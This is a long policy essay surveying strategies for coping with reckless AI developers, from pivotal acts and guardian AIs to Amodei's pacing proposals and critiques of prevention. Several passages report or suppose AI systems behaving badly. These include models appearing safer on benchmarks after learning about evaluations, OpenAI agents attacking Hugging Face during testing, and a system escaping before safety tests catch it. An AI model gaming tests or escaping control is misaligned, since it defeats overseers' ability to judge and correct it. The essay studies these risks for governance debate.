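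The best reply came from a reader who shared Critch's worries about acting alone. The reader wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts have considered regulation but are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions to do anything, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another sceptic challenged Critch to start with something far easier, such as a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Later events give Critch some support. By November 2026, Amodei could point to White House steps towards an AI incident hotline with China, and to a White House accord that encouraged companies to let in outside evaluators. Governments evidently do listen, but a hotline falls far short of the power to shut down a runaway project.

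In 2022 Critch found that the successful AI labs, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. One of dynomight's readers suspects that every major lab nevertheless has an unstated plan to stop all other builders. The labs' public statements are weak evidence either way, because a company planning to sabotage its rivals would have good reason to hide it. Such sabotage would be a serious crime in most countries, and a government that heard about the plan might seize the project first. Yudkowsky himself has said that even if alignment were solved, he doesn't see how a lab would realistically get into a position to do it, because he doesn't expect the labs' owners or governments to knowingly allow it.

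### Arriving first and staying ahead

A developer could also hope to protect the world without attacking anyone. It would build an aligned AI first, use it for defence, and use the resulting money and research to stay ahead of later developers. A reader of Critch's post suggested that the leading AI could help produce vaccines when a dangerous virus appeared, help people compromise instead of fighting, and threaten to shut down any AI that actively tried to harm many people. Such a threat would break fewer norms than shutting down every other AI in advance.

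As dynomight explains, many ways of making an AI safe also make it a poor guard against dangerous AIs. An AI with deliberately limited abilities will lose to one without limits, and an AI that only follows orders will lose to one that pursues goals on its own. An AI that only answers questions can't act, and one with restricted access to the world can't stop a dangerous AI from stealing nuclear launch codes. The guard therefore needs a frightening amount of freedom and power, perhaps including control of all weapons systems and the ability to release a protective virus on its own initiative. Its makers would have to keep it safe in some other way, such as supervising it with a weaker AI.

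If they manage this, they still have to decide what to do about the next builder, and dynomight sees only three options. They can tell the guardian to stop anyone else from building new AIs, by whatever means necessary, hope that no one will ever be able to close their lead, or hope that safety doesn't reduce effectiveness. Safe AIs are a subset of all possible AIs, so the most effective safe AI can at best match the most effective AI overall, and the third option works only if it does.

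Whether a lead lasts depends on how fast each side improves. Say the leader starts L months ahead, and makes s months of progress for every month of progress that its rival makes. If s is less than 1, the rival catches up after

L / (1 − s)

months. With a 12-month lead and safety work that slows the leader by 10%, this takes ten years. If safety work slows the leader by half, it takes two. But if the leader's AI speeds up its research by more than caution slows it down, s is above 1 and the lead keeps growing. The reader who defended this route later noticed the same weakness, and conceded that the time and money spent on safety might let a less cautious project overtake a safe one.

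Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that gains about as much. If that is true, people whose aligned AIs start with 90% of the world's resources should be able to keep roughly 90% of the influence, even in a world that also has unaligned AIs.

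Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, objected that an AI which respects people's wishes may have to respect their mistakes too. Unaligned AIs could exploit those mistakes. Humans might also fail to understand the subtle strategies they were supposed to copy. Christiano himself worried that people would hand their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Even if humans kept 90% of the influence, the other 10% might be enough to kill everyone, so this route also needs defence to be reasonably easy compared with attack.

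If a lead did last, it would raise Amadori's worry about rule by a singleton. *Alignment is not all you need* asks how anyone would enforce regulations against an actor with such superior technology.

### The deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has worked out in more detail what a careful leader should do. He calls this the "deployment problem" in *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022). A developer on the verge of very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe by rushing, but if it waits too long, someone less cautious may deploy a dangerous system. Even when its own systems are powerful and safe, others may still be building unsafe ones. The title compares AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers.

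Karnofsky hopes that at every point the cautious actors together will have enough power to contain the incautious ones. They could stop the others from deploying misaligned AI, or keep that AI from causing a catastrophe. If cautious developers gave up on AI altogether, the incautious ones would probably end up with stronger systems.

Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* describes an imaginary company, Magma, and an imaginary international agency, IAIA. Within a year, Magma could build transformative AI, which can automate most of the work of advancing science and technology. It has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. At first it concentrates on alignment and on security, because a thief who copied its model could run it without precautions. It looks for deals with its rivals, including mergers, so that nobody has to rush.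 It also tries to share information that would make other people's AI safer and withhold information that would make it more powerful, though the same information often does both. IAIA monitors AI projects around the world.

Once Magma can be confident that some of its systems are both very powerful and safe, it should deploy them urgently. They could do alignment research, patch security holes before hostile AIs find them, and watch for dangerous projects. Misaligned AIs would also have more trouble making money or gaining allies in a world full of equally powerful safe ones. If all this works, misaligned AI will stop being a major worry, although some people and governments may still try to use AI to seize power.

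If it doesn't work, Karnofsky's advice becomes much more drastic. IAIA might recommend that governments suppress AI development by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military intervention, and advanced AI might supply the surveillance or weapons. As a last resort, Magma might deploy a system with a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned if rivals are about to deploy something worse. Karnofsky warns that anyone in this position will be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first.

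The same bias affects the plan from the beginning. Every AI company can see itself as Magma, which gives it a reason to keep building more powerful AI, and it's hard to know when to stop and use the lead to work on safety. The story also assumes that Magma and IAIA are both good actors and see each other that way.

The deals with rivals depend on whether those rivals want to slow down. By 2025 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, and in an interview with Robert Wiblin he rejected the common view that everyone developing AI wants to slow down but feels unable to. He still put the odds of things going well at roughly 50% even if humanity stayed reckless. If he is right about the developers, offering to slow down together will persuade fewer of them than his earlier plan suggests.

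### Making alignment cheap

Karnofsky would find it nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, because so many players might skip the extra work. Some researchers hope to reduce that extra effort to zero.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes of the alignment tax. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system removes all of its performance, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. The actual tax is probably somewhere in between. Christiano says that companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms more alignable. Reducing the tax requires much less sacrifice from a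 selfish developer.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* speculates that alignment could even make a system more capable. The best example so far is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. All the major labs use the technique, including some that seem to care little about alignment, because it makes their models more useful. When OpenAI used it to train the first version of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, performance fell on some question-answering and translation tests, but mixing in some of the original kind of training data recovered most of the loss.

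More recent work measures the tax in reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that found such a drop and lists remedies, such as keeping the parameters most important for reasoning fixed during safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that the evidence doesn't justify assuming that the loss is unavoidable.

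The alignment tax also includes inconvenience to developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to a model's normal training mix, which requires no new algorithms, has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. This suggests the tax can be small for some current methods. But much of this work concerns how a model responds to malicious requests, and the tax could be far larger for making a superintelligence trustworthy.

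The investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that even a company or country that only wants to win the AI race has another reason to invest heavily in alignment. As AI becomes more powerful, he expects journalists, employees, company boards and national security officials to take notice and refuse to let anyone deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Poor alignment could then be the main thing holding a developer back. He compares this to the covid pandemic, when American society didn't seem to be paying attention in February 2020 but went into lockdown a few weeks later. He expects the response to AI to be clumsy too, but strong enough to block a system whose safety is in doubt.

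He may be right about commercial products. But a government project that runs its AI in secret would face much less of this pressure, and a system that escapes during testing does its damage before anyone has to approve its release.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (Dickens, 2026) responds to a remark by Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that if developers only had to train away easily detectable bad behaviour, alignment would be no harder than building the steam engine, and he wouldn't expect humanity to fail at it. Dickens thinks humanity would probably fail even then. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. Cugnot left out brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and allegedly crashed the vehicle into a wall. Later engineers could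 add brakes, but if a superintelligence lacked something equally basic, there might be no one left to correct the mistake.

Dickens describes two ways this could happen. In one, a developer aligns an AI that is not quite powerful enough to kill everyone, then scales it up. The old methods fail on the new system for reasons that small changes would fix, but the system gets past the safety tests and escapes before anyone can make them. In the other, the leading developer knows how to align a superintelligence and the alignment tax is low, but it doesn't take the time because it fears a competitor or because its chief executive wants power. Dickens accepts that humanity is probably okay if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, but thinks that combination is unlikely.

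Researchers disagree about how likely alignment is to succeed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues that progress has been so smooth that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans, which nobody has yet had to do. By November 2026 Amodei was writing that AI was surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another, so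 the easy period may be ending.

Alignment methods that are easy to adopt could do a lot of good even if some developers don't use them. In the earlier example of ten developers, the total risk fell from 65% to 10% once nine of them used a perfect method. But the tenth might want an AI that will kill people on command, and making the method easier to adopt won't change that.

### The race to the top

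A careful company might also change its rivals' behaviour by example. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and in November 2026 he explained in more detail how it is supposed to work. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Publishing detailed analyses of risk also helps the public oversee the industry.

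He stresses that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits there is a tension, because the leading company has the most influence on the others but also accelerates the whole field by being ahead. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

Amodei also has an answer to developers who don't follow the example. He argues that the same AI systems, pointed in the right direction, are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The race to the top could succeed among companies even if this defence worked badly.

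The evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own account, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. The effect is plausible when companies compete for the same engineers and job candidates can see the practice. A foreign military programme is unlikely to lose many recruits to Anthropic, and an expensive precaution that nobody outside a company can check won't attract many. Imitation can also weaken safety, since a leading company that drops a safeguard gives its rivals an excuse to do the same.

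Michael Dickens is much less impressed by the companies' record. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (2026), Dickens complains that the leading labs lobby against substantive regulation and rely on non-binding commitments that they often retract. By Dickens's figures, capabilities research gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors.

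Amodei no longer relies on example alone. In the same essay he proposes legislation, including compulsory audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still thinks pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Who does the preventing

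A pivotal act is itself a prevention mechanism, carried out by a company or its AI instead of the state. This appeals to people who have given up on governments, but gives nobody outside the company a say. Critch would give the emergency powers to other institutions, which is much closer to Barten's lasting regulation.

If alignment takes little time and money, there is no need to stop developers who would cut corners only to save time or money, and these may be most of the reckless ones. Malicious developers would still have to be stopped, as would any who wrongly believe their systems are already safe. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on someone being able to block unsafe systems, because that gives developers an incentive to align theirs. The race to the top has a similar gap, which Amodei wants to fill with legislation and defensive AI.

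Whether a leading developer's guardian AI can protect the world without a ban depends on what it does. If it stops anyone else from building AI, it is enforcing its owner's ban. Karnofsky's plan begins with defence but keeps government force in reserve, and he thinks whoever asks governments to use force should already have strong relationships with them. Those relationships, and a working version of IAIA, would take years to build, so even this plan calls for work on prevention before anyone knows whether prevention will be necessary.

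A guardian AI that leaves other developers alone and acts only when one of their AIs attacks would be a real alternative to prevention. It would have to defeat every attack, including those by AIs almost as capable as itself.

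## The case for rules that buy time and research that uses it

Some people want governments to slow AI development enough for alignment research to keep up, rather than ban it or rely on a guardian AI that has to defeat every attack. They think neither the rules nor the research would work well alone. Regulators would have to guess which systems are dangerous if they didn't have good research, and without rules the research only helps developers who have the time and inclination to use it.

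The dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe illustrates both problems. In the earlier example, research that cut the risk of an accident from 30% to 5% did harm because nobody could stop the developer from releasing the system. A licensing regime, which Guest and colleagues recommend, could have stopped the release. If the regulator refuses any system with a risk above 2%, the developer has to pay for more research before it can sell the system. Once the risk is down to 1%, society gets its benefit of 200 for an expected loss of 100, but this requires a regulator that can tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk.

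### What regulators need from researchers

To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 2% of the time, a tester needs 149 independent trials without a failure. A regulator can't run that many trials of a potential catastrophe, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it deceives its testers. Even this evidence can mislead. Großmann cites an experiment in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after researchers trained them on texts describing evaluation procedures, which suggests that a model familiar with testing can look safer than it is.

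Under one popular proposal, a company would have to make a "safety case", a convincing argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, development would stop until the company had dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would make unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let progress continue, so companies would probably continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. Westover compares the proposal to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

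This is a strong argument against rules that depend on knowing how dangerous a model is. Westover's colleagues at the AI Futures Project prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Such a cap needs much less science, because an inspector can count chips without knowing how dangerous a model is, but someone still has to choose the cap and decide when to lift it.

Regulators also need standards for the development process. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the cyberattacks of summer 2026, on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States, came from badly designed experiments with models that companies had not yet released. A rule that applied only at public release would have come too late to prevent them. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically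 based protocols for AI research, but researchers must first do the science those protocols would be based on.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, but that a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades. Karnofsky's partial solution is for AI companies to adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. The main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company promises particular safeguards if its models reach a particular capability. Policymakers would encourage this process instead of choosing between detailed rules and no rules. But a company can weaken a promise as easily as strengthen it, which is a reason to give a regulator some say in the revisions.

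### What researchers need from regulators

The most obvious reason to combine rules with research is time. Suppose alignment needs six more years of work at the present rate, and somebody will build a dangerous superintelligence in two. Doubling the rate of research would solve the problem in three years, a year too late. A rule that delayed every developer by 18 months would also fail alone, because the system would arrive in three and a half years and the solution would still take six. With both, researchers would finish six months before the system was built. The numbers are invented, but they show how two measures that each fail alone can succeed together. A delay helps little if nobody uses it, or if it does not apply to whoever would have built the dangerous system.

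Researchers also need access to the most powerful models. Companies use these models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them, so outsiders may be unable to study the systems that matter most. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse access, but a law could require them to grant it. Laws can also help get expensive safeguards adopted by requiring a developer's competitors to adopt them on the same day.

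In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, divides the work into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Capability restraint is broader than a prevention mechanism, since a company that decides to delay its own model is also exercising it.

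A shortage of one factor increases the need for another. If safety progress is fast, developers need less restraint. If nobody can evaluate the risk, developers don't know when restraint is necessary and will probably use too little or use it at the wrong time.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei explains why he thinks it is now time to slow down. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because there was no good way to use the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world, and they weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He says that slowing down to study their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

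Current models can do these things, and he calls them an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and used it to advance alignment.

He gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). In November the evaluation nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similarly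 misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
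2. Democratic coordination: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law could forbid some of these agreements, so governments would have to help.
3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as it is possible to verify compliance.

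Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. It adds that the third step, coordination with China, would have four ascending levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

### Five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, outlines a law for frontier companies. Its five principles are:

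1. Risk assessment: a company assesses alignment, monitoring and security each time it begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally. It also has to disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable, but has to follow a well-defined process.
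3. Embedded evaluators: the access that Anthropic has offered voluntarily becomes compulsory for every frontier company.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement: for the first 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency can lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing: the government blocks the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

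Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a company could still use a new model for safety work during the waiting period. Amodei prefers the thresholds in the fifth principle to limits on compute, but he proposes no values and would have an agency set them. Westover's objection applies fully to these thresholds, because they are only as good as the tests behind them. The speed limit is less vulnerable to it because the agency has to judge whether a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, which is hard, but not whether the model is safe.

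Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also supports Amodei’s view that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because it would mean giving up AI's benefits and because he worries about authoritarian states. This is in tension with his own list of possible agreements with China, the most ambitious of which is a full pause. A verified pause on both sides would address his worry about authoritarian states, but not his reluctance to give up the benefits.

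### Whether pacing leaves the race in place

People who want a prohibition object that pacing restrains the companies that agree to it but lets the race continue. Anthropic's own measures show why. The company delayed the first large training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to move staff into safety work and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. It will also try a waiting period of only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) complains that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing to 85 when the driver should stop.

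Häggström guesses that six more generations of models might take Anthropic past the point where it could stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he hopes for.

Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate a much smaller delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The estimate assumes that the legal waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in an AI model, which Lifland considers generous. The table gives the median estimates, which are very uncertain.

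| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Häggström's calculation assumes that all progress stops during a wait, but a company could keep working with its older models and human researchers, which probably explains much of the difference. If Lifland is roughly right, Amodei's speed limit falls well short of his own target.

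Lifland supports the first three principles and would like a longer wait, but thinks aligning superintelligence with high confidence will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

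Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The article also quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company had supported did none of the things the essay describes. That bill would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm.

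The objection is strongest against voluntary pacing. A law based on the five principles would bind every frontier company in the United States, including those that never agreed to slow down, so it would change the domestic race a good deal. It would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad, which would preserve the American lead while American companies slowed down.

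A model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute casts some doubt on this answer. As The New Indian Express explains, the model has a leader, a laggard and four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei's plan assumes the last of these. In the model, the laggard gives up the sprint when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. Chip controls could still buy time by slowing the sprint. But if the model is right, convincing evidence of danger would do more to end the race, and safety researchers are most likely to produce that evidence.

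### When a restriction should end

MIRI wants development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Großmann doubts that anyone ever will, at least in the sense of proving once and for all that a system is safe. People disagree about what an AI should be aligned with, their values change, and widespread use of AI may itself change them. Computer scientists have proved that even if the target were fixed, no general procedure could determine whether any given sufficiently expressive program meets it. Rare failures also add up. If a system fails once in ten million uses and a billion people use it once a day, it fails 100 times a day.

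Aligned systems can also behave badly in groups. Großmann cites a study of AI agents whose developer had trained them to follow the same written ethical principles. Organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents did, but followed the principles less well.

The proofs are about the worst case, and Großmann accepts that people can sometimes verify narrow systems under restricted conditions. A regulator doesn't need proof of perfect safety, since society accepts some risk from aircraft and medicines. So the paper doesn't rule out that alignment research could make AI safe enough, but it does give a good reason not to make "alignment is solved" the condition for lifting a ban. A better condition would be an acceptable level of risk for a particular kind of system, with continued monitoring and the power to restrict it again. Großmann worries that waiting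 for a complete solution will delay measures that society already needs.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety is a "neverending" institutional task. He says alignment is enough only if the combined effects of many systems cause no catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which reliably makes electricity or destroys cities, depending on what its users want, so the remaining danger of nuclear war is institutional. He would therefore put more effort into building governments' capacity, making companies accountable and preparing for disasters.

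One reader replied that humanity must either never build superintelligence or both invent adequate safety practices and make sure developers follow them. The reader gave the example of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which has studied potential pandemic viruses under the fairly light precautions known as BSL-2. Even so, inventing the much stricter BSL-4 wasn't a waste of time. Some people should make BSL-4 cheaper and easier to use, while others press laboratories to use it and others argue against doing the research at all.

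Casper agreed that such protocols are good to have, but thought it more likely than not that alignment methods were already good enough for safety, and that further progress would bring powerful AI sooner and make misuse worse. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents counts against this, though Casper could fairly answer that better-run experiments would have contained them. Another reader doubted that the task is never-ending, because systems much smarter than humans would transform human institutions within a few decades. That may be true, but today's institutions have to manage the transition.

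### Four cases

The benefit of more research or enforcement depends on how hard alignment is and whether prevention already exists. In the table, alignment is easy if developers can align even a superintelligence with methods they have now or will have soon, and hard if it needs many more years of work. Prevention is present if some mechanism can stop any developer in the world.

| Case | What more alignment research would add | What more enforcement would add |
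|---|---|---|
| Easy, prevention present | Fairly little safety, but better tests would let regulators approve safe systems sooner | Little, beyond closing loopholes and catching malicious users |
| Easy, prevention absent | Cheaper methods that more developers would adopt, though malicious ones still would not | A great deal, because it would make careless developers use methods that work and stop malicious ones |
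| Hard, prevention present | A great deal, because it offers a safe way to end the restriction | More time, by keeping the restriction from failing before researchers finish |
| Hard, prevention absent | Somewhat better odds for whoever builds first, and evidence that might persuade governments to act | The most, because even a partial delay gives researchers time they would not otherwise have |

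In December 2026 there was no way to stop reckless developers, despite a White House accord and several state laws, so the disagreement is mainly about whether alignment is easy or hard. Casper's view is close to the easy case, in which enforcement is the obvious priority. Lifland's is the hard case, in which enforcement is even more urgent but achieves little in the end unless research follows. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which puts him somewhere in between. Alignment research can also help people find out which case they are in.

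It is also the main thing left to do if governments never act. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that he would much prefer a global pause lasting decades, but wants a backup plan. Under that plan, the leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the others lasted, perhaps two months or six. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, helped by AIs close to superintelligence, then release a system they hoped was aligned just before their rivals caught up. Alexander admits that this is dangerous, but he thinks that if careful companies only stop and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if the others continue, they may give up the backup for a negligible increase in the chance of a global pause.

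In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that a company doesn't have to stop for good. It could pause capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. The company would lose some of its lead, but it would spend the pause on much the same research that Alexander wants, and might persuade a rival to pause too.

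## The case against prevention

Bans, licences and limits on the pace of development all give some authority a say over who may build powerful AI, and when. Some critics object that the harm comes from how people use AI, not from its development. Others accept that dangerous systems may have to be stopped but are more afraid of whoever would have the power to stop them. Many also suspect that the companies asking for rules want to keep out competitors, or expect the rules to shift development to less careful developers.

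### Danger in use

The best-known argument for aiming at something other than prevention is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to the industrial revolution, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial, and they expect it to change the world gradually, as organisations learn to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is mostly a matter of context. A criminal who wants an employee's password might use AI to search social media profiles, choose a target and write a convincing email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. The model that drafts the email has no information about whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest people. They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and staff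 training. They expect little from alignment here because training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't supply the missing context.

Limiting who may build AI also creates single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, a flaw in that model affects all of them, much as worms spread so widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A policy that relies on keeping a model secret fails all at once if someone leaks the model. And only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

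Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried than Amadori about races to the bottom. Such races have happened in meatpacking, mining and many other industries, and ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell a unit with a notoriously lax safety culture. This example partly supports the case for prevention, because Narayanan and Kapoor give some of the credit to regulators who could revoke a licence. Self-driving car accidents also happen one at a time, so a regulator can step in after the first few.

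They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements showed which. They doubt the risk mainly because, they argue, organisations don't hand important decisions to untested systems. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

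This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of an AI that behaves well on small jobs because it expects to get bigger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that better AI also helps people detect it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the company had released the model, so gradual adoption offered no protection.

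### Buying time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, that some of them will try, and that a single attack could kill millions of people. She still thinks trying to keep such AI from them indefinitely would be a mistake. Training the best model costs more every year, but the cost of matching a given level of performance drops steeply once someone has reached it. Within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip.

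Policies can target the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at the time, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Governments can realistically track the frontier, because training such a system may take hundreds of thousands of leading chips. A fixed capability gets harder to contain every year. Toner compares this to a world where advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the uranium needed for a bomb. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

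Society does get some warning, though, because experts can clearly see a dangerous capability coming before it is widely available. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, and wants governments and companies to use it for large, urgent defensive projects. They could help power companies rework their security, build defensive software with the best models, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly.

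The time to prepare may be short. Suppose open-weight models gain a new hacking capability six months after the best closed models do, and hospitals need 18 months to secure their systems. If the hospitals start work when the capability first appears, they will be exposed for a year. If forecasters see it coming six months ahead and the hospitals start then, they will be exposed for six months. Delaying the open release by another six months would remove the exposure. Toner supports such a delay, which is itself a mild and temporary form of prevention.

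Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up protective technology more generally. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. A 2024 d/acc summit, where he gave a talk called *The d/acc Vision*, covered subjects from biodefence to public epistemics, or how a society works out what is true. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that interviewed Buterin, advertised a programme that pays would-be founders' living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for a defensive technology to build a company around.

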